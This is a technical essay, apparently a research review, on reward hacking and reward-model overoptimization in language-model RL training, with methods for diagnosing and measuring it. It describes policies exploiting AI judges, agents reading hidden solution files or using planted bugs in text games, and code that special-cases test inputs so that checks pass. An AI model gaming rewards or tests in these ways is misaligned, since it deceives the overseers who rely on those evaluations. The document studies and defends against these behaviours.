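| Five small | 1.1 billion | 72.1% | 75.2% |
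| One medium | 0.8 billion | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Five medium | 3.9 billion | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One large | 3 billion | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The single medium model beat the five small ones on both tasks, with fewer parameters in total. One large model roughly matched five medium ones. The results were less consistent for PPO on summaries at the lowest $\beta$ tested. The five medium models had a higher gold score than the large one (2.04 compared with 1.73), but the single medium model beat the five small ones (1.43 compared with −0.82).

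## What does a win rate that rises and then falls mean?

Most of the training results so far are based on a win rate that rises, peaks and then falls. A win rate can fall for reasons unrelated to errors in the reward model, and a policy can peak later simply because it changes more slowly. Researchers can therefore be wrong when they read the fall as reward hacking and a later peak as resistance to it, as they usually do.

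### The original curve

The standard version of the curve comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then trained policies against the proxies using PPO with no KL penalty. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was close to

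$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ mostly sets the early gain, and $b$ sets how fast the damage builds up. (Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but their $\beta$ isn't the weight of the KL penalty.) The gold score peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$, and the gain there is $bd$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at a KL of 20 with a gain of 1.8, and the score is back at its starting level by a KL of about 150. Lowering $b$ to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL of 106 and raises the gain there to 3.1.

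Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed. By this formula, a reward model that is harder to exploit should produce a higher and later peak.

The amount of preference data matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gold gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further optimisation brings no more gain and may do harm. Ten times as many comparisons adds only 2.3 to $\log M$, so it pays for about 2.3 more units of KL. They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, using best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of responses instead of PPO. Two reward models of equally good design can thus peak at different points because one had more data.

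*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The study covered methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline in win rate.

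### The same curve with a rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found this pattern with a checklist-based AI judge as the proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each response against about 30 criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's responses to 1,000 other medical questions. The stronger judge's score, which they treat as the gold score, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 points to 44.

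Their remedy is to drop a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same shortened list, so their scores remain comparable. A stock layout that satisfies "well-organized" is then rewarded only on steps that keep that criterion. The table compares no dropout with dropping about half the criteria, on the medical questions and a second set about science. "Overclaimed" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

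| | Peak gold score | Mean gold score, steps 400–600 | Overclaimed, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

With dropout, the gold score peaked at about the same height but fell less afterward. On science, it fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Both policies peaked near step 200. If dropout had only slowed learning, its peak would have come later. The two policies also earned about the same reward on the full checklist during training. At the same level of overclaiming, the dropout policy had the higher gold score (31.3% versus 28.5% on medical questions at 40% overclaimed). Nearly every setting had only one run, so these differences could be smaller than they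 look.

The method adds noise to the updates without estimating uncertainty, and the noise is greatest for responses whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. The win rate can therefore fall more gently without any knowledge of where the reward is wrong, so a gentler fall with a distributional reward model does not by itself show that the model has identified those errors.

### Other reasons for a fall

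When the optimiser fails, the proxy reward usually falls along with the gold score, because the policy is losing its ability to earn the reward it trains on. Sudden jumps in KL or in the error of PPO's critic often come first. *ProRetrieval* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell optimiser failure from hacking. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to write small search programs with either GRPO or DAPO, a variant with different clipping and sampling rules. Performance peaked at 0.809 with GRPO and 0.808 with DAPO. The GRPO run then degraded after step 550 and dropped sharply by step 1,200, while the DAPO run stayed stable. *ProRetrieval* attributes the decline to programs that exploited loopholes in the reward. The DAPO policy could have exploited the same loopholes, so the choice of optimiser must have affected whether the policy ended up doing so.

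A policy may also lose diversity and give nearly the same response to a prompt every time. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, then falls. If entropy starts falling well before the gold score drops, the loss of diversity may be the cause. But hacking also reduces diversity, since a policy that has found a high-reward template tends to repeat it. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, average entropy late in training was 0.295 without dropout and 0.347 with it. A run that keeps entropy high without changing the reward would help to show whether the loss of diversity or the hacking came first.

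Training can make responses too short or too long. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO, and they grew without limit when the length penalty was removed from the paper's own method. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a length penalty that seemed to work at first, when quality reached 72.8% and the median reasoning shrank to 6 tokens. With more training, the share of responses with any visible reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality fell to 64.8%. The policy was following the reward as written, so the problem was how the developers had combined quality and length.

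A win rate can fall because responses grow until they reach the maximum length and are cut off. Suppose complete responses win 50% of comparisons throughout training and truncated ones win 10%. If the truncated share rises from 5% to 40%, the overall win rate falls from 48% to 34%, even though the complete responses are as good as before. Reporting the win rate separately for complete responses would reveal this, as would raising the limit. In Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, every late response reached the limit. They describe these responses as mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, so truncation was probably a result of the reward hacking as well as a cause of lower scores.

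Forgetting shows up on tasks that the training prompts don't cover. Training changes the policy's weights to suit the new prompts, and skills that those prompts don't reward can deteriorate even if the reward is perfectly accurate. The BNRM policy that got worse at common-sense sentence completion may be an example. If win rates fall only on prompts unlike those in training, forgetting is a plausible explanation, and mixing some of the earlier training data back in should help.

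The total number of refusals can't show whether a policy like Sun and colleagues' scalar-trained one is hacking its reward, so evaluators need to count refusals of harmless and dangerous requests separately. If refusals increase on harmless requests, the reward model is overrating them, and the policy is hacking its reward. If they increase mainly on dangerous requests, the annotators may have wanted that, and the win rate may be falling because the judge gives more weight to helpfulness than the annotators did.

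Finally, a biased gold evaluation can produce this pattern. A constant bias moves the whole curve up or down without bending it, as Yang and colleagues point out, but a bias towards or against some style can bend the curve as the policy adopts that style. In *SanSi* (2026), for example, a question-answering model's exact-match score fell from 32.5% to 9.6% during training. The model was as accurate as before, with the share of its answers that a grader accepted going from 37.0% to 37.5%. The score fell because the answers grew from 2.6 words to 5.5 on average, and exact match counts "Dr. Socrates (1935)" as wrong if the reference answer is "Dr. Socrates".

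### Two collapses in detail

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. The reward was the sum of five terms. The main term measured the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Another added points for answers that drew on the retrieved text, and the other three subtracted points for excessive, repeated and malformed searches. The model could earn the bonus or avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

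At step 500, exact match on held-out questions averaged 26.8%. By step 1,000 it had fallen to 19.9%, while the training reward stood near 0.50 and the score for using retrieved text was about 88%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, producing overlong responses that were truncated. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416, so a limit that was too short can't have been the root cause.

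Verma concludes that the structure of the reward was to blame, and changed it so that the extra terms count only to the extent that the answer is correct. If $F$ is the word overlap, from 0 to 1, the new formula multiplies those terms by

$$\frac{F}{1+e^{-F}}$$

which is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. The hacking stopped, according to Verma.

The fall in exact match by step 1,000 looks like hacking, although a grader that accepts longer answers would rule out the problem in *SanSi*. It is less clear whether the breakdown at step 1,302 is also hacking. In a separate experiment, a policy trained on word overlap alone also collapsed, even though it had no extra points to earn, which suggests that unstable training can cause a collapse without the loophole. Another policy, trained on the five terms without the new multiplier, did worse but did not collapse, which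 suggests that the loophole doesn't always lead to a collapse.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating the two. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own responses and learns from the probability that a teacher model gives to each token, so the teacher acts as a reward model. The paper compares a teacher and student for which this worked with a pair for which it went badly. The pair that went badly was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student.

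The training loss settled as smoothly in the bad run as in the good one. By the end of the bad run, 99.4% of the student's responses to competition mathematics problems hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's. Diversity fell in both runs, but much more sharply in the bad one. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so a developer who watched only loss and accuracy would have thought the run a modest success.

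To find the cause, Cui and colleagues ranked the student's responses from before training by how much more likely they were under the teacher than under the student. The top tenth were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. They probably ranked highly because repetitive text is easy to predict. Training then made such responses common. When Cui and colleagues kept the teacher but ignored every response that hit the length limit, the student recovered, and its average accuracy on four tests rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the gain was only 0.5 points.

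The evidence for hacking here is stronger than a win-rate curve alone could provide. The optimiser was working, bad responses already received higher rewards before training began, those responses became more common during training, and withholding the reward from them reduced the damage.

### Why a later peak is weak evidence

Suppose two policies follow the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, but one moves along it at two-thirds the speed of the other. The faster one peaks at step 640 and the slower one at step 960, even though the reward model is equally exploitable in both cases.

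Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The table below uses that rule and their formula, assuming the gold score peaks at a KL of 41. It shows the gold score as a share of that peak. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Step | KL, faster policy | Gold score, faster policy | KL, slower policy | Gold score, slower policy |
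|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 10 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 640 | 41 | 1.00 | 18 | 0.94 |
| 960 | 92 | 0.89 | 41 | 1.00 |
| 1,280 | 164 | 0.61 | 73 | 0.95 |

Both policies fall to 61% of their peak scores, the faster one at step 1,280 and the slower one at step 1,920. At step 1,280 the slower policy still has 95% of its peak score, so a plot that ended there would make it look far more robust and make the difference look permanent.

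Many ordinary adjustments make a policy change more slowly, including a lower learning rate, a stronger KL penalty and smaller rewards. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise it at the same KL, so they compare the penalty's effect to early stopping. If an uncertainty penalty just halved every difference in reward, the best policy for each $\beta$ would be the best policy for the original rewards at $2\beta$, so the curve of gold score against KL would not change. To improve that curve, the penalty has to change which responses training makes more likely.

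The steps in the example are those at which Sun and colleagues' scalar and PURM policies peaked under the AI judge, so the delay alone could occur without any gain in robustness. PURM's peak was also 5.6 points higher, which is stronger evidence of a gain, because moving more slowly along the same curve can't raise its highest point. It can slightly raise the highest measurement, because a slower policy has more checkpoints near the top. With a standard error of 3 points, the best of six equally good checkpoints will score about 0.7 points higher on average than the best of four. A higher peak may also come from more accurate mean rewards, with no contribution from the spread.

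A higher win rate at equal KL is even stronger evidence, because it removes the effect of training speed. The comparison works best for policies trained with the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimisation. Some changes to a policy also add KL without affecting any reward, and noisy rewards can cause such changes. A policy that looks worse at equal KL may therefore have made more of these changes without exploiting the reward model more.

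### An order for checking

The proxy and gold scores come first, measured on the same responses at the same checkpoints:

| Proxy score | Gold score | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Hacking, or a judge that dislikes the policy's new style |
| Falls | Falls | The optimiser or critic |
| Flat | Falls | Forgetting, lost diversity, or a reward that has reached its ceiling |
| Rises | Rises | A hack that the gold evaluator shares, if the responses look worse |

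When a reward has several parts, each part needs its own curve. For a distributional reward model, this means plotting the mean reward and the deduction for uncertainty separately, since a shrinking deduction can raise the total. The heights of proxy curves from different reward formulas aren't comparable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), early training rewards under three formulas ranged from 0.045 to 0.113, although exact match was nearly the same. The rewards differed partly because one formula gave credit for well-formatted wrong answers.

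Next, plotting the gold score against KL shows whether two policies differ in more than how fast their KL grows. If the curves coincide, the method has delayed the decline without making the reward model harder to exploit. If they separate, the developer can check how length, the share of truncated responses, entropy and refusals change around the point where the gold score starts to fall. A measure that changes before then is a possible cause, and the developer can test it with a new run that changes only that measure, for example by raising the length limit, as Verma did.

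The last step is to read responses, ideally to the same prompts at the peak and well after it, especially where the proxy score rose and the gold score fell. A reader who doesn't know which checkpoint produced each response can assess whether the later one is really worse, and whether it is padded, evasive, cut off or just phrased in a way the judge scores lower. It also helps to read the starting model's highest-scoring responses from before training. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the long, repetitive answers that later became dominant already scored highest at that stage.

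## What do training curves leave untested, and what would test it?

A training curve shows one optimiser over a limited number of steps, scored by an evaluator that makes its own errors. Most curves for distributional reward models come from a single run, so a win rate that stays high to the end has several possible explanations. Longer runs, other evaluators, repeated training and a few control runs could rule out most of them.

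### Delay and prevention

In both of Sun and colleagues' experiments, PURM's policy eventually deteriorated, so the curves can support the claim that PURM delays reward hacking, but not that it prevents it. A curve that never falls is harder to interpret, because the policy may not yet have produced outputs that exploit the reward model's flaw.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies with GRPO for 300 steps, with 256 responses per step and AI judges as the only reward. It built one judge to accept every answer that lacked the expected box around the final result. A policy primed with this pattern began exploiting the judge at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A policy that had not been primed wrote only five such answers in 76,800 responses and never learned to exploit the judge. Its training curve would have looked normal, although the judge still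 had the flaw. At that rate, the policy would have needed 18,000 steps to write 300 such answers, though each reward would have made the next one more likely. Even if a hack never appears in 76,800 responses, its true rate could still be as high as one in 25,600 (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The obvious remedy is to train until the slower policy reaches the stage at which the faster one collapsed. In the earlier illustration of Gao and colleagues' formula, both policies had lost 39% of their peak gain by the time they had trained for twice as many steps as they took to peak. In the April experiment, that point would come around step 3,000 for the scalar model's policy and step 6,000 for PURM's. The plot ends at about step 3,500, when PURM's policy would still have 99% of its peak gain according to the formula.

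Following one run for longer isn't quite enough, because a checkpoint with a KL of 10 does not necessarily have the highest reward a policy could reach at that KL. Eisenstein and colleagues raised this objection to reading the trade-off between reward and KL from a single run, so they trained a separate policy for each weight on the KL penalty and ran each one roughly to convergence. Otherwise, a reward model could look robust simply because the optimiser had not yet made full use of it.

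Best-of-n sampling with a very large n searches harder for high-reward responses without any training. Because the weights don't change, an unstable optimiser or forgetting by the policy can't explain a fall in quality as n grows. Either the reward model is overrating the responses it selects or the gold evaluator is underrating them. A developer can draw 10,000 responses to each prompt once, store them, and reuse them to test every reward model and every smaller n.

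The win rate measured by the proxy doesn't show whether the proxy is any good. Jain and colleagues note that when the proxy selects the best of n responses and then compares it with a fresh response from the starting model, the selected response wins with probability $n/(n+1)$. That is 91% for ten responses and 99.9% for a thousand, however poor the proxy is. They cite a result by Huang and colleagues that the loss in true quality can grow with the square root of n, so going from 100 responses to 10,000 could make the loss ten times as large. In Jain and colleagues' own experiments, with four reward models and two language models on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, plain best-of-n got worse beyond a certain n.

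Best-of-n sampling still misses hacks that reinforcement learning would build up gradually. Suppose a reward model overrates ten stylistic habits, and each appears independently in 10% of the starting model's responses. The highest-scoring of 10,000 responses will usually have six of them, because a response with all ten would turn up only once in ten billion. Reinforcement learning can strengthen each habit separately until all ten appear in nearly every response. A reward model should be called hard to exploit only if it withstands both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

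### Evaluators with the same mistakes

A gold score is more informative when the evaluator is more independent of the reward model used in training. Bai and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in two, trained a policy with a reward model trained on one half, and scored it with a reward model trained on the other. The two models' scores drifted apart as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap may understate the hacking, because the reward models' base models shared the same pretraining data. Sun and colleagues' April experiment used the same split-half design, so a gold evaluator with different preference data and a different base model would have been a stronger check.

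Comparing several independently pretrained reward models can also give a warning of reward hacking without a gold evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps of PPO and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, particularly with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between models that didn't share a pretraining run. Falling agreement is evidence that the policy has reached responses whose ranking the preference data don't determine, but stable agreement doesn't rule out reward hacking, since every model may overrate the same padding.

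AI judges not trained on the preference data avoid some of these shared errors, but policies can exploit them too. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies against judges of different sizes from one model family, then showed their hacks to Llama-3.2-3B, a judge from another family. Hacks found against the two larger judges partly fooled it, with transfer scores of 0.07 to 0.36. Hacks found against the smallest judge hardly did, with scores of 0.05 and −0.18. A judge from another family is therefore a useful check, but it may well miss hacks that fool a fairly capable judge.

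*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reviews other work with similar findings. Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on school mathematics using verdicts from a judge without an answer key. The judge passed more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat, and the errors carried over to judges from other model families. Another 2026 study found that policies easily hacked judges that don't reason before answering. Policies trained on reasoning judges scored well with a separate gold judge, but partly by writing adversarial outputs. So a strong judge that wasn't used in training can also give high scores that are undeserved.

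Random errors by a judge can hide a lead but can't create one. If a judge picks the wrong winner at random in 20% of comparisons, a real lead of 10 points shrinks to 6. A stylistic bias, however, can create a lead. If a judge wrongly awards the win to one padded response in four, and one policy pads 40% of its responses while the other pads 20%, the first policy gains a 5-point lead from padding alone, which is nearly as large as PURM's lead over the scalar model under GPT-4o-mini.

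Human evaluation is the natural way to test what training curves leave out, provided the evaluators don't repeat the original annotators' habits. They need to judge blind, with time to check facts and citations. A random sample of prompts gives a fair estimate of the win rate. A second sample, of responses on which the proxy and the AI judge disagree most, is better for finding hacks but can't be used to estimate how common they are. Two AI judges from different model families can cover the remaining prompts.

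### How large a lead could be noise?

With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} = 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. The difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of 3.2 points. PURM's peak was 4.4 points above that of the best ensemble. If that lead came from 500 prompts, its 95% interval would run from about −1.8 to 10.6 points, so it would be inconclusive. For independent samples, a difference of 4.4 points needs roughly 1,000 prompts to reach the usual threshold of significance.

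A paired comparison gets more out of the same prompts. Some prompts are easy enough for both policies to beat GPT-4o and some are so hard that neither does, and neither kind helps to distinguish the two policies. The evidence comes from prompts on which only one of them wins. With 500 prompts, a lead of 4.4 points means that one policy won 22 more than the other, but the precision depends on how many prompts they split:

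| Prompts that only one policy won | How they divided | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 136 to 114 | 3.2 points |
| 160 | 91 to 69 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 2.0 points |

The first row assumes that one policy's success on a prompt is independent of the other's. In the last row, the same lead would be statistically significant. Publishing the result for every prompt would let readers do this calculation and would take no extra work. The judge could also compare the two policies' responses directly, instead of comparing each with GPT-4o's.

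Pairing removes the noise due to the choice of prompts but not the noise due to training. If win rates vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2. Averaging five runs of each method reduces this to 1.9, which is small enough to distinguish a 5.6-point lead from noise.

The step at which a policy peaks is even less certain than the height of the peak. Sun and colleagues may have evaluated their policies once every 64 steps, since the peak steps in their later experiment, including 640, 896 and 960, are all multiples of 64. In that case PURM, at 960, peaked one checkpoint after the method that peaked at 896. If a policy followed Gao and colleagues' formula and gained 40 points by its peak at step 960, its score would be only 0.1 points lower at step 896 and 2.5 points lower at step 640. With a standard error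 of 2.2 points at each checkpoint, the highest measurement could easily fall several checkpoints away from the true peak. Fitting a smooth curve to all the checkpoints would give a steadier estimate of the peak step.

Reporting the highest point on a curve also overstates performance, because the highest measurement tends to have an error in its favor. If five checkpoints near the top are equally good and their errors are independent, the best measurement will be about 2.6 points too high on average. With three equally good penalty weights and five checkpoints for each, the best of the fifteen measurements will be about 3.9 points too high. A method with three settings to choose from would therefore score about 1.3 points higher than an equally good method with one setting. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint correlates the errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

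The solution is to choose the checkpoint and the penalty weight on one set of prompts and report the win rate on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to tune on a small sample. The researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 code directories, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. If the full set includes the original 15, agreement on the others was only about 41%.

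### Controls for the spread

More runs and better judges would show whether PURM's lead is real, but not whether the spread is responsible for it. For that, researchers need to change the spread while leaving everything else alone. All the runs below use a single distributional reward model, so the mean reward for any response is the same in each:

| Run | Reward for a response |
|---|---|
| Mean only | Its mean |
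| Own penalty | Its mean minus a penalty for its own spread |
| Score-matched penalty | Its mean minus the average penalty of responses with similar means |
| Shuffled penalty | Its mean minus the penalty of a randomly chosen response with a similar mean |

An ordinary scalar reward model with a well-tuned $\beta$ would complete the set, since training a distributional model may change the means.

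The score-matched run is a scalar control that gives each response the average penalty for its score. It keeps any flattening of high rewards, which a scalar model could reproduce by applying the same curve to its scores, but discards whatever the spread reveals about an individual response. Subtracting one constant from every reward wouldn't work as a control, because it leaves the policy update unchanged. The shuffled run keeps the full range of penalties but assigns each one to a different response, so they act as noise. Scores for each prompt can have an arbitrary offset, so researchers should subtract each prompt's average before matching means. They also need to update the matching as the policy changes.

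The possible results, compared at equal KL, would mean different things:

| Gold score at equal KL | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four runs tie | The penalty at most delays the decline |
| The three runs with penalties tie and beat the mean | Reshaping the reward helps, and a scalar model could do the same |
| Own and shuffled penalties tie and beat the other two | Noise in the reward helps, as it may in rubric dropout |
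| The response's own penalty beats all the others | The spread identifies responses that the reward model overrates |
| The response's own penalty does worst | The penalty steers the policy away from good, unusual responses |

A tie is informative only if the experiment could have detected a difference. If the standard deviation between runs is again 3 points, five seeds per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 points. Ten seeds would give the same chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points. Running ten seeds for each of the five methods would take 50 training runs, which is a lot of compute but feasible with a 3-billion-parameter policy.

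Best-of-n sampling is a good first test because it takes less compute than RL training: researchers can apply all the penalties to the same stored responses. A score-matched penalty has little effect on which response is selected, since it rarely changes the order of the scores. If giving each response its own penalty works no better than shuffling the penalties among responses at any n up to 10,000, the compute needed for the training runs is hard to justify.

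Planting known flaws in the reward model makes the test even sharper. The flaws have to go into the comparisons that train the reward model. For example, researchers could choose a rare format, such as answers in verse, make sure that it is no better than prose, and label the verse as the winner in some of those comparisons. Adding three points to the reward model's output for some phrase after training would be an unfair test of a distributional model, because its spread could not reflect the flaw.

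The number of mislabelled comparisons determines what the spread can do. Take the Bayesian last layer from earlier, with a prior variance of 1, and suppose it has learned to give verse one extra point. The policy starts out writing verse once in a thousand responses and trains with $\beta$ at 0.1. The table shows the deduction under Hahami and colleagues' variance rule and how often the ideal KL-penalised policy would then write verse:

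| Mislabelled comparisons | Variance of the extra point | Deduction | Verse after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, no penalty | not used | 0 | 96% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 points | practically none |
| 2,000 | 0.0025 | 0.01 points | 95% |

The penalty eliminates the hack when only five comparisons favour it, but makes almost no difference when 2,000 do. A fair test needs to plant both the rare and the common version, because testing only one would make the method look either completely successful or useless. The test also needs a rare format that really is better than prose, with five correctly labelled comparisons, because the penalty would suppress that format too.

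The flaw's initial frequency also matters, as the unprimed policy in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* shows. In a run of 76,800 responses, a format that occurs once in a thousand responses would appear about 77 times without any reinforcement, and one that occurs once in a hundred would appear about 770 times. Researchers can prime the policy to write the format at a chosen rate and then count only the increase. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* likewise measures exploitation as a rise from step 0, so that the judge's initial errors don't count as hacking.

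### Counting hacks directly

When researchers know exactly what the hack is, a program can count it without a gold evaluator. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, apply this idea to AI agents that play text games. They wrap each game in a mock file system that the agent can explore with simple commands, and plant opportunities to cheat there. They define each hack as a function of what the agent has observed and what it does next, which returns 1 if the action triggers the hack and 0 otherwise.

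The games contain four kinds of planted opportunity to hack. Thirteen single-player games have a hidden file with the solution, and five of those games also have a bug in their source code. In Wordle, for example, the bug accepts words that are too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. Eight two-player games have a file that reveals the opponent's instructions and another that lets the agent insert text into what the opponent reads. Each trajectory is a sequence of three games with shared memory, and the hack rate is the share of trajectories in which the agent triggered at least one hack.

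The average hack rate across twelve models was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The average was 34.8% for the planted bugs and 3.8% for tampering with the opponent's text. In separate experiments with five models, harder games mostly led to more hacking, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Small samples affect these counts as much as they affect win rates. Each model played five trajectories per game, so the planted-bug rates of 28% for GPT-5.4 and 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 correspond to 7 and 9 trajectories out of 25.

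The counts are exact but open to interpretation. Opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the agent did it out of curiosity, and the standard instructions don't forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think much of the behavior was deliberate: some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and a model that had hacked once almost always did so again in later games.

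Roth and colleagues tested finished models and left training in these environments to future work. Reward-model researchers could use the same design to track hacking during training. They could run a detector for the planted format on every response at every checkpoint and plot the number of hacks beside the win rate. If the win rate fell while the count stayed at zero, the planted flaw could not be the cause. A zero count wouldn't show that the policy was honest, though, because the detector only finds hacks that exploit the planted flaw.

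Including an impossible task can reveal some of the others. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, runs that had exploited the evaluation reported a perfect score on a set of 47 contract-analysis cases, while the same system scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. One of the cases happened to be impossible to pass, so the perfect score exposed the cheating. A developer could easily include a few such cases on purpose.

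### Larger policies and rewards from programs

The policies trained on PURM, QRM and BNRM had 3 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. A larger policy might find more of a reward model's errors, or it might earn high rewards more often by doing the task well and rely less on those errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found that weaker judges within a family led to faster hacking, which suggests that the relative strength of the policy and the evaluator matters. But changing the judge doesn't show what changing the policy would do. Researchers would need to train policies of several sizes on the same distributional reward model, then repeat the experiment with larger reward models to see whether a method's advantage persists when both are larger.

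The training experiments with PURM, QRM and BNRM don't cover agents that use tools and earn their reward from a program or a test, a setting where hacking is well documented. Roth and colleagues cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30% of its runs on research-engineering tasks. The distributional methods described so far don't carry over directly to this setting. If an agent writes code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, every test passes and the reward is 1. Running the tests again gives the same result, so the reward has no spread, even though the code is useless.

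The uncertainty in this case is whether code that passes the tests is correct. A separate model could estimate the probability that it is. If that model gave a passing program a 60% chance of being correct, the reward distribution would put 60% on 1 and 40% on 0, and a pessimistic rule could lower the effective reward below the mean of 0.6. At $\beta = 0.5$, the exact version of Hahami and colleagues' rule would lower it to about 0.37. The agent could then learn to write incorrect code that the second model rates as likely to be correct, so the method would need the same controls as before. It would also need to be compared with a simpler defence, which is to keep half the tests hidden during training. Code that special-cases the visible tests will usually fail the hidden ones, and the gap between the two pass rates measures the hacking without a reward model or a judge.
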